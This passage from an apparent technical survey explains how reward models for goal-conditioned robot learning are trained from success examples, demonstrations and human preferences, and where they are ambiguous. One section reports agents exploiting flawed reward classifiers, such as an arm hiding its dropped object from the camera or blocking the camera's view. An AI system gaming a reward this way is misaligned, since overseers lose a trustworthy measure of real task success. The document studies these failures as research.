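where every loss uses the label "failure". The learner can therefore estimate the loss on failures without knowing which attempts failed. With 50 demonstrations, this brought the lifting agent close to expert performance. But η has to be chosen in advance. When it was too low, the classifier labelled everything a failure, and when it was too high, everything a success. The best value for lifting was 0.5, and Xu and Denil kept it fixed even though the true share rises as the agent improves.

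Both remedies require a guess at how often the agent succeeds, which is one of the things a reward model is meant to measure. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) combines them for fixed datasets. It trains a first classifier with a correction like Xu and Denil's, then trains a second using only the trajectories that the first scored lowest as "safe" negatives.

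Having many goals makes another solution possible. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied agents that follow instructions in BabyAI, a grid world where a typical instruction is to put a green ball next to a red key. Their positives were full demonstrations instead of single states, but the same problem arises when the agent's successful episodes are used as negatives. To measure how much harm this does, they used the true reward only to remove those episodes from the negatives. With an eighth of the demonstrations that behaviour cloning needed, success rates on three tasks rose from 81–90 per cent to 93–99.5 per cent.

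This is only a diagnosis, because it requires the true reward. The practical method pairs each of the agent's episodes with a different instruction, chosen at random. If the agent put the green ball next to the red key as instructed, the episode is almost certainly a failure for "put the blue box next to the grey ball". This removes most of the mislabelled successes, however good the agent becomes.

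However, if a swapped instruction mentions an object that isn't in the room, the classifier can reject the pair regardless of what the agent did. Żołna and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier to tell complete demonstrations from ones cut short, and averaged the two rewards. The combination exceeded 99 per cent on all three tasks with an eighth of the demonstrations. With a sixty-fourth, it achieved at least 96 per cent, compared with 27 to 60 per cent for the standard method.

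Swapping relies on instructions being mostly incompatible. This assumption is reasonable in BabyAI but less so in ordinary language. An episode in which the agent puts the green container in the bowl also satisfies "take the green container off the table", so pairing it with that instruction would create a new false negative.

### LOReL: learning from descriptions of old data

With swapped instructions, the negatives don't need to come from the agent. In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) used a method called LOReL to train a classifier entirely on existing recordings. They started with 3,000 episodes of a Franka arm at a desk with drawers and a cabinet, recorded while other policies were training. Many of the episodes accomplished little. Crowd workers watched them and described what the robot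 did in the form of a command, producing 6,000 descriptions with 1,699 different wordings, including "open the top left drawer" and "do nothing". Nair and colleagues discarded episodes in which the robot did nothing or the workers couldn't tell what it was doing.

The classifier R(s_0, s, g) takes the first image of an episode, the current image and an instruction, and estimates whether the change between the images satisfies the instruction. The first image matters for instructions such as "move right", which depend on where the robot started. Training minimises

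−E_positives [ log R(s_0, s, g) ] − E_negatives [ log(1 − R(s_0, s, g)) ]

Each positive example consists of an image from near the start of an episode, an image from near the end, and the episode's description. Some negative examples replace the description with one from another episode. Others keep the description but reverse the order of the images, so that opening a drawer looks like closing it.

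Both kinds contain errors. Two workers may describe the same task in different words, so a swapped description can still be true. Reversal also fails for some instructions. For example, a recording of someone moving a stapler still shows the stapler moving when played backwards. Nair and colleagues acknowledge the noise from swapped descriptions but found that the classifier still learned well.

The robot chooses its actions using a separate network that predicts future images from a sequence of actions. It tries out many sequences in this network, scores the predicted outcomes with R and carries out the sequence with the best score. The table gives success rates over 10 attempts per task on the physical robot.

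| Instruction | LOReL | Without reversed negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Open the left drawer | 90% | 30% |
| Open the right drawer | 40% | 0% |
| Move the stapler | 50% | 0% |
| Reach the marker | 70% | 70% |
| Reach the cabinet | 80% | 80% |

The average was 66 per cent with reversed negatives and 36 per cent without them. Reversed negatives made no difference when the arm only had to reach something, but they were essential when it had to change something. Without them, a classifier can do well by recognising which object is involved and ignoring what happened to it. The stapler task improved even though many of its reversed negatives were probably mislabelled.

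In simulation, Nair and colleagues also compared LOReL with giving the robot an image of the goal. Using pixel distance to that image worked no better than acting at random, because the robot tried to match the position of the arm in the picture instead of moving the objects. Warde-Farley and colleagues had predicted this problem for visual similarity.

LOReL scores only the difference between two images, so it cannot learn an instruction such as "close the drawer slowly". Its negatives don't come from the agent, so an improving agent cannot contaminate them with successes, but the classifier also never learns from the agent's mistakes.

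### States that no negative resembles

When a classifier is trained with a fixed set of negatives, p_negative replaces p_policy in the formula for D*. In a state that appears in neither the examples nor the negatives, D* is 0/0, so the training data doesn't constrain the classifier's output. If the network happens to output a high value there, the agent is rewarded for visiting that state.

Xu and Denil found agents doing this even when the reward model was trained on correctly labelled states. An arm meant to lift an object dropped it but kept collecting reward because its gripper was out of the camera's view. Another, meant to stack two cubes, blocked the camera's view of all the objects. False positives also affect much larger models. In a simulated drawer task, *CriticHack* (2026) found that training against two recent robot reward models increased both successes and wrong-object failures,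 while training against the true reward increased only successes.

VICE and AGILE correct these errors by using the agent's own states as negatives. Once the agent starts visiting a misleading state, p_policy rises there and D falls. But D falls for real successes in the same way, so reducing false positives creates false negatives. The classifier cannot distinguish the two cases without more information from the operator.

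Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, get that information by asking a person. At regular intervals, their method picks the state with the highest D among those visited since the last question and asks the person whether its image shows a success. Active learning methods more commonly query the states where the classifier is least certain, but Singh and colleagues found that this worked poorly. Their aim is to catch false positives, which by definition have high scores and are where the agent is heading, rather than to classify every state accurately.

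Singh and colleagues tested this on a physical Sawyer arm that saw only camera images. They also adapted VICE to learn from stored data, which made it fast enough for a real robot. The tasks were pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box, and putting a book into any free slot on a shelf. Each task began with 80 success images. The person then answered 25 questions for the mug, 50 for the cloth and 75 for the book during training, which took about one and a half to four hours. The table gives success rates over 10 trials.

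| Method | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Questions only | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE only | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| VICE with questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ten trials are few, but the differences are large, and the combination also had the best overall results in simulation, with five runs per method. The questions play a different role when combined with VICE. VICE already uses every visited state as a negative, so a "no" changes nothing, but a "yes" adds a new positive that often looks more like the agent's own behaviour than the original photographs did. In the combined method, the questions therefore mainly counteract false negatives, while VICE counteracts false positives.

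The book task also shows an advantage of a classifier over a single goal image. The robot usually chose the nearest free slot, whereas a single goal image would have committed it to one slot regardless of where the robot started.

### Goals without any examples

Singh and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each task and list this as a limitation. If each goal needed 80 examples and 25 questions, AGILE's 990 instructions would require more than 100,000 human judgements, and each new instruction would require another 105. A classifier that takes the instruction as an input could avoid this if it generalised to instructions for which it had no examples.

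Bahdanau and colleagues tested this by removing 10 per cent of the 990 instructions from both the examples and the agent's training. AGILE succeeded as often on these instructions as on the ones it had trained on. This is good evidence that it had learned more than a list of commands, but the test was fairly easy. The held-out instructions came from the same small grammar, and the main version of the network was assembled from modules that matched the words of each instruction. Many instructions also have an equivalent, since putting a circle directly north of a square is the same as putting the square directly south of the circle, so the training set may have included equivalents of some held-out instructions.

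The classifier also remained useful when the environment changed. After training, Bahdanau and colleagues made all red squares immovable, which cut the success rate on instructions involving them from 98 to 52 per cent. Training the agent further with the classifier frozen raised the rate to 69 per cent without any new examples. The agent needed new ways to carry out the instructions, but the criteria for success had not changed.

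Nair and colleagues tested LOReL on new wordings of familiar tasks. LOReL converts each instruction into numbers using a language model already trained on ordinary text. In simulation, where a program had written all the training instructions, the average success rate over six tasks was 56 per cent with the original wording. It fell to 51 per cent when either the verb or the noun was unfamiliar, and to 46 per cent when volunteers rephrased the instruction freely, for example as "spin nozzle left" for "turn faucet left". When the same language network was trained on the robot data alone, success fell from 40 per cent with the original wording to 21 per cent with the volunteers' versions.

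## What can demonstrations reveal about the reward for each goal?

A demonstration shows both how a task should end and how someone got there, whereas a photograph of the result shows only the end. The route matters for an instruction such as "put the green container in the bowl without touching the tape". If the person's hand goes around the tape every time, even though the direct route is shorter, the detour is evidence that touching the tape lowers the reward.

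A learner can copy the demonstrator's actions, as behaviour cloning does, or it can infer a reward that explains those actions and then find its own way to earn that reward. Inferring the reward is harder, but the same reward may still be correct when the environment changes and the old actions no longer work. However, many rewards can explain the same demonstrations, and some lead to the wrong behaviour in a new environment.

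### Inferring a reward for one task

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator usually, but not always, chooses good trajectories. In a deterministic environment, the probability of a trajectory τ is

p_θ(τ) = exp(R_θ(τ)) / Z_θ

where R_θ(τ) is the trajectory's total reward under a reward model with parameters θ, and Z_θ is the partition function. HIPI used the same kind of distribution for relabelling, but with known rewards and an unknown task.

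Suppose there are only two routes to the bowl, and the demonstrator goes around the tape in nine recordings and over it in one. The best-fitting rewards satisfy exp(R_around − R_over) = 9, so the total reward for going around is log 9 ≈ 2.2 higher than for going over. The recordings determine only this difference, so totals of 2.2 and 0 fit as well as 102.2 and 100.

When there are too many routes to list, the learner improves θ step by step to make the demonstrations more probable. It moves θ in the direction

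Σ_{s,a} [ ρ_demo(s, a) − ρ_θ(s, a) ] ∇_θ r_θ(s, a)

where ρ_demo(s, a) measures how often the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and ρ_θ(s, a) measures how often an agent trained on the current reward model would do so. The update raises the reward where the demonstrator goes more often than the agent, and lowers it where the agent goes more often. Once the two frequencies match, the reward stops changing.

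Computing ρ_θ takes the most work, because the learner has to solve a new reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a closely related formulation as the most popular at that time. Adversarial methods reduce the computation by improving the policy and the reward model together. As Yu and colleagues explain, these methods train a classifier to tell demonstrations from the agent's behaviour and build the reward into the classifier's formula, as VICE does for success examples. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) removes the inner reinforcement learning problem. It first fits the demonstrator's action probabilities with a classifier, then finds the reward by repeated regression, and it performed as well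 as maximum-entropy methods or better.

Extending the model to many goals means adding the goal to the reward:

p_θ(τ | g) = exp( Σ_t r_θ(s_t, a_t, g) ) / Z_θ(g)

The learner now maximises the average log-probability of the demonstrations, each paired with its own goal. Because one network computes the reward for every goal, demonstrations of "move the cup to the bed" can help the network recognise the bed in "go to the bed".

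### Goal-conditioned adversarial imitation

Ding, Florensa and colleagues (2019), in *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning*, combined demonstrations with hindsight relabelling in a method called goalGAIL. It builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the demonstrator's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for actions that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator. In goalGAIL, the discriminator D(s, a, g) also takes the goal as an input. Training repeats these steps:

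1. Choose a goal at random, run the policy and store the episode.
2. Draw steps from the agent's episodes and from the demonstrations.
3. Relabel most of the agent's steps with later states from the same episode, as in hindsight experience replay.
4. Replace the goals of the demonstrated steps with later states from the same demonstration.
5. Update the discriminator, compute the rewards and train the policy with an off-policy algorithm.

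The fourth step, relabelling, turns each demonstration into many. A recording of a walk from one room to another becomes a demonstration of how to reach the doorway and every other point on the way. This assumes that the demonstrator took close to the shortest path between any two points. If the person moved the tape aside before returning for the container, the relabelled recording would include moving the tape as part of the way to reach the container.

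The reward for a step is

(1 − δ) × 1[s′ = g] + δ × log D(s, a, g)

with δ = 0.1 at the start of training. The first term is the ordinary known reward for reaching the goal, so goalGAIL uses demonstrations to speed up learning and still relies on a program to recognise success.

Ding and colleagues tested goalGAIL on four simulated tasks, with 20 demonstrations for each. The tasks were moving through four rooms, pushing a block, and using a Fetch arm to place one block or stack two. goalGAIL learned much faster than hindsight relabelling alone on all four. GAIL alone also learned quickly at first but then stopped improving. Its discriminator can reward an agent for resembling the demonstrator, but the agent gets no signal of whether it has reached a goal far from the demonstrations.

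The discriminator also worked better with flawed demonstrations than behaviour cloning did. When the demonstrator chose random actions part of the time, adding behaviour cloning to hindsight relabelling barely helped, while goalGAIL still benefited from the demonstrations. The discriminator could also learn from recordings without actions, by classifying the change from s to s′ instead, so a person can demonstrate a task by moving the robot's arm by hand.

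The method cannot be applied directly to instructions, because a later state in a demonstration does not come with a sentence. Zhou and Small (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, 2020) trained a network to generate the missing sentences, and used them to relabel trajectories while learning both a policy and a reward function. Their method clearly outperformed several alternatives at following instructions in the Room-2-Room navigation dataset.

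### Rewards for instructions in unfamiliar houses

In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) tested whether an inferred reward transfers better than a copied policy. Their example is the instruction "go to the fruit bowl". A suitable reward function only has to detect a fruit bowl in what the agent sees, which works in any house, whereas a policy has to produce the right turns, which differ between houses.

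Language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL) trains one reward network across many houses with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The network receives an instruction and four small images, one for each direction, in which every pixel is already labeled, for example as "bed". The dataset has 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated house layouts, with 10 demonstrations per training task. Each instruction has the form "go to X" or "move X to Y". During training, the learner has a complete map of each house, so it can compute ρ_θ exactly.

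The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. For every method except the cloned policy, a planner with a map computed the best policy for the learned reward, including in the new houses.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| GAIL | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| LC-RL | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Network trained on true rewards | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

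The cloned policy failed in new houses even though it had learned from the exact probabilities of the best actions rather than from 10 demonstrations. GAIL matched LC-RL on the training tasks but did worse in new houses. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which does not correspond to the true reward. The discriminator's output changes with the agent's behaviour, as does the output of AGILE's classifier.

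The comparison with cloning gives LC-RL an advantage, however, because the planner had a map of the new house and the cloned policy did not. An agent that had to learn by trial and error from the LC-RL reward completed only 8.0 per cent of tasks in new houses, about the same as the cloned policy. Exploration was much of the problem, since even an agent learning from the network trained on true rewards completed only 9.2 per cent. The experimenters then added hints based on the best possible route, which again required a map. Success rose to 57.5 per cent with the network trained on true rewards, but only to 14.9 per cent with LC-RL.

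The inferred reward was also harder to learn from, and Fu and colleagues suggest this is because it contains small, meaningless variations. A planner ignores these because it takes into account the large reward at the goal, but an agent that has never reached the goal may follow them. The reward model also made a systematic error in the "move X to Y" tasks, where it often rewarded the agent for carrying the object to the right place without putting it down. This false positive stops the agent one action before it completes the task.

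### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Better training cannot remove every error, because even perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's behaviour leaves the reward ambiguous. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. Let R be a list with one reward for each state. Let P* contain the probabilities of moving between states under the demonstrator's actions, and P_a the probabilities under some other action a. The demonstrator's values satisfy V = R + γP*V, so V = (I − γP*)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The demonstrated actions are optimal exactly when no other action leads to a higher expected value at the next step, or P*V ≥ P_aV in every state. Substituting for V gives

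(P* − P_a)(I − γP*)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this condition because it makes every policy optimal. Doubling a valid reward or adding two valid rewards also produces a valid reward. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if any reward makes the demonstrated policy strictly better than the alternatives, infinitely many do, even when rewards that differ only in scale count as one. To choose among valid rewards, Ng and Russell added a preference for those that separate the demonstrated policy as far as possible from the others. This selects one reward, but the preference comes from the algorithm's designer, not the demonstrator.

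Another source of ambiguity is potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where Φ(s) is the potential of state s. Over an endless trajectory, the additions are

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s_0), so the shaping changes the return of every trajectory from the same starting state by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, proved that no other kind of addition to the reward preserves the best policy in every environment. Multiplying the reward by a positive number also preserves it, but any other change can alter the best policy unless more is known about the environment.

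A demonstrator who sometimes makes second-best choices reveals more, since the frequencies show how much better one action is than another. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this is still not enough. For any function v(s) whatsoever, exactly one reward produces the observed policy π and has v as its value function:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) ]

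Here λ measures how much the demonstrator values randomness. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward consists of |S| × |A| numbers. The policy provides only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves one free number per state, or one per state for every goal if the reward depends on a goal.

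If v is zero, the reward becomes λ log π(a | s), which is higher for actions the demonstrator was more likely to take. This reward explains the demonstrations perfectly, but in a new house it is no more useful than a cloned policy. If the demonstrator turned left in the hall to reach the kitchen, the reward still favours turning left when the kitchen is on the right. Inverse reinforcement learning can therefore transfer only if some further constraint rules out such rewards. LC-RL had to find one reward network that explained demonstrations in many houses, using only what the agent could see.

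Demonstrations leave some numbers in the reward undetermined, which also makes it risky to infer success from the reward for a single step. Shaping can move reward from the step where the agent reaches the goal to earlier steps, so a high reward need not mean that the agent has reached the goal. A success classifier's output is at least intended to indicate whether it has.

### The red block or the left block?

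Shaping changes the reward but not the best behaviour. Demonstrations can also leave open a choice between rewards that lead to different behaviour.

Suppose an operator demonstrates "go to the red block" on a table with one red and one blue block, and the red block happens to be on the left every time. A learner that doesn't yet know what the words mean can explain the demonstrations with a reward of 2 for reaching the red block, or with a reward of 2 for reaching the left block. If the reward for reaching the other block is 0, the maximum-entropy model gives the demonstrated block a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or 88 per cent, under either reward.

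| Layout | Chance of choosing red if red is rewarded | Chance of choosing red if left is rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Red block on the left | 88% | 88% |
| Red block on the right | 88% | 12% |

In the first layout, both explanations predict the same behaviour, so even a thousand more recordings in that layout would not distinguish them. Recordings of "go to the left block" would also look the same there. But if the operator swaps the blocks and then goes to the red one, a single demonstration multiplies the odds of the "red" explanation over the other by e² ≈ 7.4. Three such demonstrations multiply the odds by about 400.

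If nobody swaps the blocks, the choice depends on the learner's prior assumptions. For example, position might be easier for a network to detect than colour. A language model trained on ordinary text could favour the right meaning of "red", but that information would come from the text.

### Demonstrations from several environments

Changing the environment can also remove much of the ambiguity in v(s). Cao and colleagues proved that two demonstrators with the same reward can be enough to identify it up to a constant, if their environments or discount factors differ in the right way. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a practical test. Writing the reward once for each demonstrator and setting the two expressions equal gives

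v_1(s) − γ_1 E_1[v_1(s′)] − v_2(s) + γ_2 E_2[v_2(s′)] = λ log π_2(a | s) − λ log π_1(a | s)

There is one such equation for every state and action, and there are 2|S| unknown values. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the equations supply 2|S| − 1 independent constraints. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the equations always supplied the necessary 35. In a grid world with 100 states, observing two demonstrators, whose moves went astray 40 and 20 per cent of the time, was enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

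The test always fails when the environment contains something that changes independently of the agent and everything else, such as the wind. An agent that receives extra reward whenever the wind blows north has no reason to act differently, so its behaviour cannot reveal the extra reward. Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of demonstrators can identify the reward in this case.

The commanded goal has the same property, because the agent cannot change it during an episode. So even perfect demonstrations of every goal leave a separate unknown constant in each goal's reward. The constant does not affect how the agent pursues that goal, but it can distort comparisons between goals, as happens in relabelling without a partition function.

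An agent can act well without knowing the exact reward. In a windy grid world with 400 states, demonstrations from four wind conditions left the reward ambiguous, but every reward consistent with them produced the best policy under new wind conditions. Rolland and colleagues show that this happens when a demonstrator in the new environment would add no information about the reward. Restricting the possible rewards in advance also helps. In a model of a firm's investments, two demonstrators supplied 552 constraints, but identifying the reward without restrictions required 799. Once the learner knew that the reward was a weighted sum of three quantities, including sales and investment, it could recover the reward exactly.

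These results assume that the learner knows how the demonstrators choose actions, including how far ahead they plan. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examined two demonstrators with unknown discount factors. In a toy problem, it found a reward that reproduced their behaviour for every pair of discount factors it tried, but about 40 per cent of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. People also make systematic mistakes that none of these models describe.

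*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) gives a general framework for working out which ambiguities a given kind of data leaves and whether they matter for its intended use. Another response is to keep all the rewards that fit the demonstrations, and *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli) estimates this whole set from fixed data. For the operator with two blocks, the set would contain both "red" and "left", so the next demonstration should use a layout where the two disagree.

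### Scoring motion against successful demonstrations

Recent robot reward models learn from far larger and more varied collections of demonstrations. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, trained one on videos of people using their hands and on recordings of many robots, with no examples labelled as failures. The model predicts how the scene would change over the next half second if the task were going well and compares the prediction with what happened, rather than looking for a reward that would make the demonstrators' behaviour optimal.

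The model receives an instruction and four earlier video frames. A fixed network turns images into lists of numbers, so both the predicted change v and the actual change u are arrows in the same space. The score combines their directions and lengths:

m = exp( −| log( ‖u‖ / ‖v‖ ) | )

r = cos(u, v) × m − 0.3 × (1 − m)

The score is at most 1, and any value below −1 is raised to −1. A perfect match scores 1, and a movement of the right size in the opposite direction scores −1. If the robot stalls, m is close to 0 and the score is about −0.3. The model can therefore penalise a robot that has stopped just short of the goal, whereas a model that estimates progress from the current image might still give it a high score.

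Zhang and colleagues tested Dream2Reward on 400 episodes from a real robot. A randomly chosen success had a higher average score than a randomly chosen failure about 95 per cent of the time. The figure was 93 per cent for ROBOMETER and 41 per cent for Robo-Dopamine, two reward models based largely on progress. Without the instruction, Dream2Reward's figure fell to 80 per cent. But 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, while all 166 failures came from a trained policy, so some of the difference in scores may reflect whether a human or a policy was controlling the robot.

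A second experiment avoids this problem by measuring how well robots performed after training. Each reward model scored the same demonstrations and policy episodes for four tasks, such as putting a cucumber on a plate, and the scores then guided the robot's policy. Over 200 trials per method, the success rate was 34.5 per cent with Dream2Reward, 28 per cent with ROBOMETER, 22.5 per cent with Robo-Dopamine and 17 per cent with behaviour cloning alone. Dream2Reward's lead over ROBOMETER could be due to chance, but its lead over behaviour cloning is too large for that.

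The score measures resemblance to demonstrated motion, so it also reflects the demonstrators' habits. If a robot makes the right movement twice as fast, u is twice as long as v, m is 0.5, and the score drops from 1 to 0.35. The lower score is sensible if speed is dangerous, but otherwise it penalises the robot for improving on the demonstrations.

### Using demonstrations to choose practice goals

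Demonstrations can also help an agent that has another source of reward. Duan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling*, use them to decide what the agent should practise. Their method, Cago, treats each demonstration as a series of increasingly difficult goals:

1. Start the agent in the first state of a demonstration.
2. Count how often the agent has come close to each demonstrated state in past episodes.
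3. Find the last state with enough visits, for example 100, and choose a goal near that point in the demonstration.
4. Let the agent try to reach the goal, then hand control to a cloned policy that explores further.
5. Train the agent on the results and update the counts.

The reward is −D(s, g), where D is a learned estimate of the travel time from s to g. Cago also needs a hand-set threshold for deciding whether the agent has come close to a demonstrated state.

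Duan and colleagues tested Cago on 11 difficult simulated tasks with robot arms and hands, using 10 or 20 demonstrations per task. Cago beat all the main alternatives on the five MetaWorld arm tasks and was the only method with high success rates on the three ManiSkill tasks. Performance fell considerably when the agent always practised the final goal, or moved through the demonstration on a fixed schedule regardless of its ability. The main practical limitation is that someone has to return the environment to the start of a demonstration before each training episode.

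During training, the last state of the demonstration serves as the final goal. In a new situation there is no demonstration, so a second network must predict the final state from the agent's current observation. The ambiguity about the reward can then lead this network to predict the wrong goal. If the red block was on the left in every demonstration, the demonstrations don't determine which block the robot should be touching after the blocks are swapped.

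## How can human preferences supply the reward for each goal?

If the demonstrations fit two explanations, the operator can ask someone to choose between them. After swapping the blocks, the operator could record one clip of the robot touching the red block and another of it touching the left block, which is now blue. Anyone who understands "go to the red block" can pick the better clip, without knowing how to control the robot or how to score the clips.

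Comparisons can also rank failed attempts. Suppose the instruction is "put the green container in the bowl", and one attempt puts the tape in the bowl while another only moves the container towards the bowl. A success classifier should give both a low score, but a person would probably prefer the attempt with the container. If the instruction were "put the tape in the bowl", the person would probably prefer the attempt with the tape. Neither preference shows whether an attempt succeeded. This matters little for an agent with one goal, but it is a problem when a learner has to compare scores between goals.

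### Fitting a reward to comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without showing them the reward. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and chose the better clip, called them equally good or declined to compare them. A network learned rewards that predicted these answers, while the agent learned to maximise those rewards and produced new clips.

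Each of these tasks had its own reward model. For many goals, the model can take the goal as an input. Let R(τ, g) be the sum of r(s, a, g) over the steps of clip τ. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, then gives the probability that a person prefers clip τ_1 to clip τ_2 for goal g:

P(τ_1 ≻ τ_2 | g) = exp R(τ_1, g) / ( exp R(τ_1, g) + exp R(τ_2, g) ) = σ( R(τ_1, g) − R(τ_2, g) )

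As before, σ converts a score to a probability. The reward model minimises

L = −Σ [ μ log P(τ_1 ≻ τ_2 | g) + (1 − μ) log P(τ_2 ≻ τ_1 | g) ]

where the sum runs over all the comparisons, each with its own goal. The label μ is 1 if the person preferred τ_1, 0 if they preferred τ_2, and ½ if they called the clips equal.

If the totals differ by 2, the model predicts that people will choose the better clip 88 per cent of the time. As the difference grows, the predicted chance of a mistake approaches zero. But people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random. This lowers the 88 per cent to 84 and caps every prediction at 95 per cent.

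The agents learned most of the tasks from between 15 minutes and five hours of human feedback, and people judged less than 1 per cent of the agents' experience. About an hour was enough to teach a backflip, for which there was no obvious reward function to write. An hour is not long for one goal, but an hour for each of AGILE's 990 instructions would add up to about six months of full-time work, unless comparisons for one instruction also taught the model about others.

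### Rescoring old experience

Off-policy algorithms reuse stored steps, which causes a problem when the reward model keeps learning. Each stored reward came from the model at the time, so the replay buffer fills with rewards that the current model would no longer give. Christiano and colleagues mostly avoided this by using algorithms that learn from fresh data, which need far more experience.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, solved it by recomputing the rewards. Their method works as follows:

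1. Let the agent explore without any task, rewarding it for reaching states far from those it has already visited.
2. Show a teacher pairs of clips and record the preferences.
3. Update the reward model.
4. Recompute the reward of every step in the replay buffer with the new model.
5. Train the agent off-policy, then return to step 2.

PEBBLE calls the fourth step relabelling, but it differs from hindsight relabelling. Suppose a stored transition has the goal g. Hindsight relabelling replaces g with another goal g′ and needs r(s, a, g′), which makes a failed attempt at g useful for learning about g′. PEBBLE, extended to many goals, would keep g and only update the estimate of r(s, a, g).

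A learner could do both, but it would also have to rescore the relabelled copies. If it chose g′ by comparing rewards, as HIPI and AIR do, a later change in the reward model could also make g′ the wrong choice.

PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks, using 1,400 comparisons. A version of Christiano and colleagues' method did not match its counterpart trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons. A program made these comparisons using the true reward, so they contained no human error. In tests on a four-legged robot, rescoring the buffer improved learning considerably, and exploring before learning from comparisons improved it further.

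Lee and colleagues also gave preferences themselves. An agent trained on a benchmark's hand-written reward walked using only one leg and still got the maximum score. When trained with 200 human comparisons instead, the same simulated body walked on both legs.

### What comparisons within one goal leave open

Suppose a reward model fits all the comparisons perfectly. Now add a constant c(g) to the reward for every step under goal g. For two clips of H steps each, the difference in total reward becomes

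[ R(τ_1, g) + H c(g) ] − [ R(τ_2, g) + H c(g) ] = R(τ_1, g) − R(τ_2, g)

Adding a constant to a goal's rewards changes neither the predictions nor the loss, so the data allow any offset, and a different one for each goal. Christiano and colleagues normalised their rewards to an average of zero for this reason. This is harmless with one goal, but with many, setting each goal's average to zero assumes that the stored behaviour is equally good, on average, for all of them.

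The offset doesn't change the best policy for a single goal if all episodes have the same length. But if an episode ends when the agent succeeds, a large positive offset rewards the agent for delaying success. The offset also determines which scores are above zero, so a positive score doesn't mean the agent has met the goal.

Clips of different lengths would help, because the offset would then change the difference by (H_1 − H_2) c(g). Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that unlimited comparisons between fragments of any length determine the reward of every possible step, if people make errors exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Some of these comparisons are between a single step and an empty fragment, whose total reward is zero by definition. A person would probably struggle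 to compare a tenth of a second of arm movement with an empty fragment.

The scale of each goal's reward depends on an assumption about the raters. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark with simulated teachers, write this assumption explicitly as a rationality constant β, which multiplies the rewards in the preference model. At β = 0 the teacher answers at random, and as β grows the teacher stops making errors. If β can differ between goals, the model becomes

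P(τ_1 ≻ τ_2 | g) = σ( β(g) [ R(τ_1, g) − R(τ_2, g) ] )

Doubling the reward and halving β(g) leaves the raters' choice probabilities unchanged. A learner that sets β to 1 for every goal therefore treats differences in the raters' reliability as differences in reward. Suppose the reward for a good clip is 1 higher than for a bad one for both "put the container in the bowl" and "put the container down gently". If raters choose the good clip 88 per cent of the time for the first instruction and 62 per cent for the second, because gentleness is hard to see on video, the learned reward differences will be about 2 and 0.5.

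Perfectly consistent raters would not solve this. Skalse and colleagues point out that noiseless comparisons reveal less than noisy ones, because they show only the order of the clips. If the model can fit every answer, training can keep lowering the loss by making the rewards larger, so the final scale depends on when training stops or on a penalty for large rewards. The order alone may not determine the best policy, even for one goal. Someone who ranks three outcomes as best, middling and worst has not said whether they would prefer the middling outcome for sure or an even chance of the best and the worst.

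### When the highest score picks the wrong goal

These gaps matter when a learner uses the reward model to choose a new goal for an episode. Suppose there are three episodes of 10 steps each and two instructions, "put the green container in the bowl" and "put the tape in the bowl". Suppose also that the reward model has learned every difference within each goal correctly but adds an offset of 0.5 per step for the container instruction, which raises each episode's total for that instruction by 5.

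| Episode | Container, correct | Tape, correct | Container, learned | Tape, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: puts the tape in the bowl | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B: puts the container in the bowl | 3 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
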